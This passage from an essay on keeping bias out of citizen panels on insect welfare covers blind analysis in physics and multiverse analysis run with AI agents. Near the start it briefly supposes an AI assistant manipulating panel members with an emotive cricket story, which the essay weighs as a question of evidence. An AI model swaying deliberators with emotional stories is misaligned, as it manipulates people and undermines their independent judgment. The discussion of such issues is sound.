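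Under this item, the clerks would look for ballots with writing on them before counting anything, and would send the interpreter the note about compensating farmers. The note obviously comes from someone who voted yes, but the interpreter wouldn't know that the panel's result depended on it. If the interpreter found nothing in the plan about conditions, the ballot would count as a yes, and the panel would endorse the view by 8 votes to 7. Someone who thinks conditional support isn't support could fairly call this a bad result, but nobody would have chosen it because of the totals.

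The cricket story is harder to judge blind. A transcript shows which members were moved and which argued back, so the interpreter could often guess how the panel voted. If the organisers supplied only the assistant's messages, the interpreter would have much less idea of the votes, but couldn't see whether the members had questioned the story or simply given in to it, which may be the best evidence of whether the assistant manipulated them.

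## Alternatives to a complete plan: masked results and many parallel analyses

The interpreter in the organisers' eighth item rules on doubtful cases before the clerks count the votes. Physicists run whole experiments on the same principle. In masked analysis, which they call blind analysis, someone alters the data or the result by a secret amount, and the analysts see the true answer only after they have settled the method. Because they don't know which choice would favour which answer, they can make decisions as problems come up, whereas a plan has to foresee every decision.

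### How physicists hide an answer

Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early case. The physicist Dunnington wanted to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his result depended on an angle in the apparatus. He asked his machinist to pick an arbitrary angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

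Later teams have chosen masking methods to suit what they are measuring. In a search for a rare particle decay, they hide the part of the data where the decay would appear until they have fixed their rules for selecting events. The KTeV experiment, which was measuring a very small number, had its software multiply the result by a secret +1 or −1 and then add a secret constant. The analysts could see how far a correction moved the result, but not in which direction.

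The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures the magnetism of a short-lived particle called the muon, used two masks. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) explains that physicists outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the data to a secret frequency. According to the experiment's *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026), the range of possible frequencies was 50 parts per million wide, about 400 times the uncertainty of the final result. Each of the five analysis groups also worked with its own secret offset, so they couldn't drift towards one another's answers. Near the end they switched to a shared secret offset and compared results, which exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses. The groups fixed these problems before anyone knew the unmasked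 result.

A mask is most useful when something unexpected goes wrong. The Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to measure how matter clusters, set tests that its analysis had to pass before the team could see the result. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) reports that the analysis failed several of these tests at the last stage. The team suspected a problem with one of its six groups of foreground galaxies and left that group out, though it never found the cause. If the team had already seen the result, readers could have suspected it of discarding inconvenient data. The team later found that leaving the group out had not meaningfully changed the result. It also credits a detailed plan that set out how it would make such decisions, so the mask supplemented the plan.

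Physicists can still correct mistakes after they unmask their results. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives the unwritten rule that a team should change nothing at that point unless people would think the team stupid for not making the change.

### The case for masks outside physics

The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of masked analysis in a 2015 essay in *Nature*. In an interview with Stanford News (2015), MacCoun said that physicists adopted it because they happened to notice their own bias, not because they were especially prone to it. He suggested that a separate team monitor the real data in medical trials, in response to the objection that masked researchers might miss harm to patients. He and Perlmutter don't want to make masking compulsory, and they want researchers to test its benefits and drawbacks.

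Outside physics, researchers usually mask results by shuffling the data. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends having the data points randomly reordered, ideally by someone independent of the study. In a trial of a cold remedy, this person could shuffle the record of who took the remedy and who took a placebo. The researcher could still see that recovery times were badly skewed or that many diaries were missing, and choose a suitable test, without seeing whether the remedy worked.

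Masking the data lets researchers correct a plan without making the study exploratory. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* notes that even a reasonable departure from a preregistered plan demotes a study to exploratory. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychology study that used both preregistration and masking, the analyst found an inconsistency in the plan and fixed it while the data were masked. The researchers still counted the analysis as purely confirmatory, which seems right because the analyst couldn't have known which result the fix would favour.

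Golub (2023) argues in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* that physicists have little need to mask their results. One of his examples is a team searching for a particle decay that they expected to be extremely rare. When they heard that another laboratory had found the decay to be about a hundred times more common than the earlier limit allowed, one of them looked at a different part of the data and immediately saw the signal, which had been visible there since the first day.

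The evidence that masking results prevents much bias is also thin. Roodman presents published measurements that agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time, but he accepts that this proves nothing about any one of them. Golub replies to similar examples that the accepted values of physical quantities shifted when techniques improved, which can happen without bias. His argument is weaker for moral questions, where people often want a particular answer and no better instrument will correct them.

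Masking can also fail. In *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026), another galaxy survey, an outside collaborator prepared three versions of the data, two of them altered, and the team drafted results for all three. In the final stages, the main authors accidentally learned which version was real. They report that this changed none of their choices, which readers have to take on trust.

### A facilitator who doesn't know whom a ruling helps

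For the insect panels, the counterpart of a masked analyst is a facilitator who settles disputes without knowing the votes, like the interpreter in the eighth item. In the earlier calculation with coin-flip panels, organisers who could accept any of three verdict rules after counting the votes adopted the view 75% of the time. If a facilitator had to pick one of those rules before the count, the organisers would adopt the view 34% or 50% of the time, depending on the rule.

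Masking the results may also help opponents agree. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, suggest that it could prevent fruitless arguments between scientists who published a finding and those trying to replicate it, since both sides can check the data's quality before either knows the outcome. Similarly, before the ballots are unsealed, an animal charity and a farmers' union could agree on whether a newspaper feature had spoiled the last three panels.

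Disputes about what the AI assistant said are harder to mask. Golub quotes Roodman and a colleague, who doubt that any mask works when people must inspect events one by one, as they must when reading a transcript. The organisers could borrow KTeV's secret sign. For each disputed incident, a clerk would write a mirror image and toss a coin to decide which version the facilitator reads. For the cricket story, the mirror image would be an equally moving story about a bankrupt farmer. Whichever version the facilitator read, the ruling would apply to the real incident. But the facilitator might reasonably think that a cricket's injury bears on the question more directly than a farmer's bankruptcy, in which case the two stories aren't mirror images.

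Using an AI model as the facilitator wouldn't remove the need for masking, because algorithms are not necessarily impartial, as *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* points out.

A physicist can choose a method without seeing the result, but panel members can't weigh an argument without seeing where it leads. Masking therefore keeps wishful thinking out of decisions about the reflection, such as which panels count, but not out of the reflection itself.

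### Running every defensible analysis

Masking the results still yields only one analysis, and another reasonable team might have chosen a different one. Bertran and colleagues recall that of the 29 human teams that studied football referees and red cards, 20 found significant evidence of bias against players with darker skin and 9 did not.

Multiverse analysis, which Breznau and colleagues also used, deals with this by reporting the whole spread of defensible results. A specification curve displays these results by lining up the estimates from lowest to highest above a grid that marks the choices behind each one, so readers can see which choices raise or lower the estimate. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* argues for this kind of openness over a record of how a researcher's plans changed, because it shows directly how far a result depends on the method.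 Researchers traditionally had to list the analyses by hand, which was laborious and covered only the options they thought of.

Miao and colleagues used their AI agents to draw up the list. They also proposed a number, the m-value, that measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone might reasonably have run. The calculation takes the data as fixed and lets the analysis vary:

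m = 2 × the smaller of (share of acceptable analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

Suppose a researcher reports that a remedy shortens colds by 1.5 days, and reviewers accept 40 ways of analysing the data. Here the m-value is twice the share of those analyses that give an effect at least as large as the reported one. If only the reported analysis gives 1.5 days or more, m is 2 × 1/40 = 0.05. If the researcher had instead reported 0.6 days, and 16 of the 40 analyses gave at least that much, m would be 0.8. A p-value instead reflects how results would vary across new data if the analysis stayed the same, so the 1.5-day result could have a p-value of 0.01 and still be the largest of the 40 estimates. If researchers picked acceptable analyses at random, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05.

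Miao and colleagues tried this on the immigration question. They added 20 agents with no stated view to the 20 on each side, and pooled every model the agents had fitted. After an AI reviewer removed those with serious errors, 4,392 analyses remained, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned 0.040, which is 2.8 times the width of the average analysis's 95% confidence interval (0.014). So for this question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the limited sample did. The full set of analyses cost about $100.

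Miao and colleagues then placed 897 results reported by 42 human teams on the map. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, nearly three times the share that random picking would produce. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues regard this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

That may be right, but other explanations are possible. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme because the map is incomplete. Miao and colleagues also screened the agents' analyses for serious errors but don't describe screening the human ones. An analysis that understates uncertainty will look extreme even if no one selected it. When they rebuilt the map with another company's AI system, the m-values ranked the human results in nearly the same order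 (a correlation of 0.93).

An extreme m-value also doesn't show that a result is wrong. If a remedy works only when people take it on the first day, and only one of the 40 analyses accounts for this, the best analysis will give an extreme result.

### Many reflections on the same question

The organisers could treat their own procedure this way. Suppose they choose two orders for the briefings, two sets of briefing texts and three AI models, which makes 12 versions of the plan. They convene six panels for each version and apply the four-of-six rule. In this invented result, the view wins under 7 of the 12:

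| What varies | Versions in which the view wins |
|---|---|
| Evidence of insect pain comes last | 6 of 6 |
| Farmers' livelihoods come last | 1 of 6 |
| First set of texts | 4 of 6 |
| Second set of texts | 3 of 6 |
| AI model A | 2 of 4 |
| AI model B | 3 of 4 |
| AI model C | 2 of 4 |

If the organisers had run only one version, they would have announced a clear verdict either way. The table instead shows that the verdict depends mostly on which briefing comes last. If the order made no difference, a split of the seven wins this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

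One scientific example of such reporting is the Many-Analysts Religion Project, in which Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and colleagues asked 120 teams whether religious people report greater well-being, and whether this depends on how normal religion is in their country. All but three teams found clear support for the first claim, while only 65% did for the second. Readers can judge how firm each finding is much better from these shares than from one team's answer.

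The main obstacle to running the panels is cost, since six panels of 15 citizens for each of twelve versions would require 1,080 people. Simulated panels would be far cheaper, but they would show only how AI models respond to the briefings.

### Who draws up the list

The result depends on which versions someone decides to count. An animal charity could add a third order that also ends with insect pain, and if it worked like the first, the view would win in 13 of 18 versions (72%). A farmers' union could instead add an order that ends with livelihoods, and the view would win in 8 of 18 (44%). Both additions are defensible, so the organisers need to publish the list before they see any votes, and outside reviewers should check it. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in data analysis, where what counts as a "reasonable" analysis depends on the standards someone chose.

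How the analyses are weighted matters as much as which ones are included. Suppose that 10 of the 40 analyses of the cold remedy leave out smokers, and that the 1.5-day result is one of them. Counting all 40 equally gives those ten a quarter of the weight. Someone who thinks half of all sensible researchers would leave out smokers would give them half, which raises the m-value from 0.05 to 0.10. Miao and colleagues made a choice of this kind when they ran equal numbers of agents for each view, and they say an m-value has meaning only relative to a stated set of analyses.

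Many runs can also give false reassurance. The 4,392 analyses came from 60 agents, and each agent's models resemble one another because it built them on its earlier results. Miao and colleagues therefore treated the agents, not the models, as the units when they calculated their uncertainty. Bertran and colleagues warn that different AI models may also share blind spots because they have similar training data. This makes the 0.93 correlation less reassuring, since both systems could have overlooked the same methods. If the answers of any two runs have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 runs is only about as precise as the average of five independent ones (100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8). A public body that announced "100 AI reflections agree" would greatly overstate its evidence.

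Finally, the public body still has to decide whether to change the law. Seven wins out of 12 doesn't mean a 58% chance that insect suffering deserves substantial weight. Seven wins would satisfy a rule that requires a simple majority of versions but not one that requires ten, so the organisers would need to choose the rule in advance. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives similar advice to physicists when several groups analyse the same data. But any rule that counts the versions equally assumes that ending with farmers' livelihoods is as fair as ending with insect pain, and somebody has to defend that assumption.
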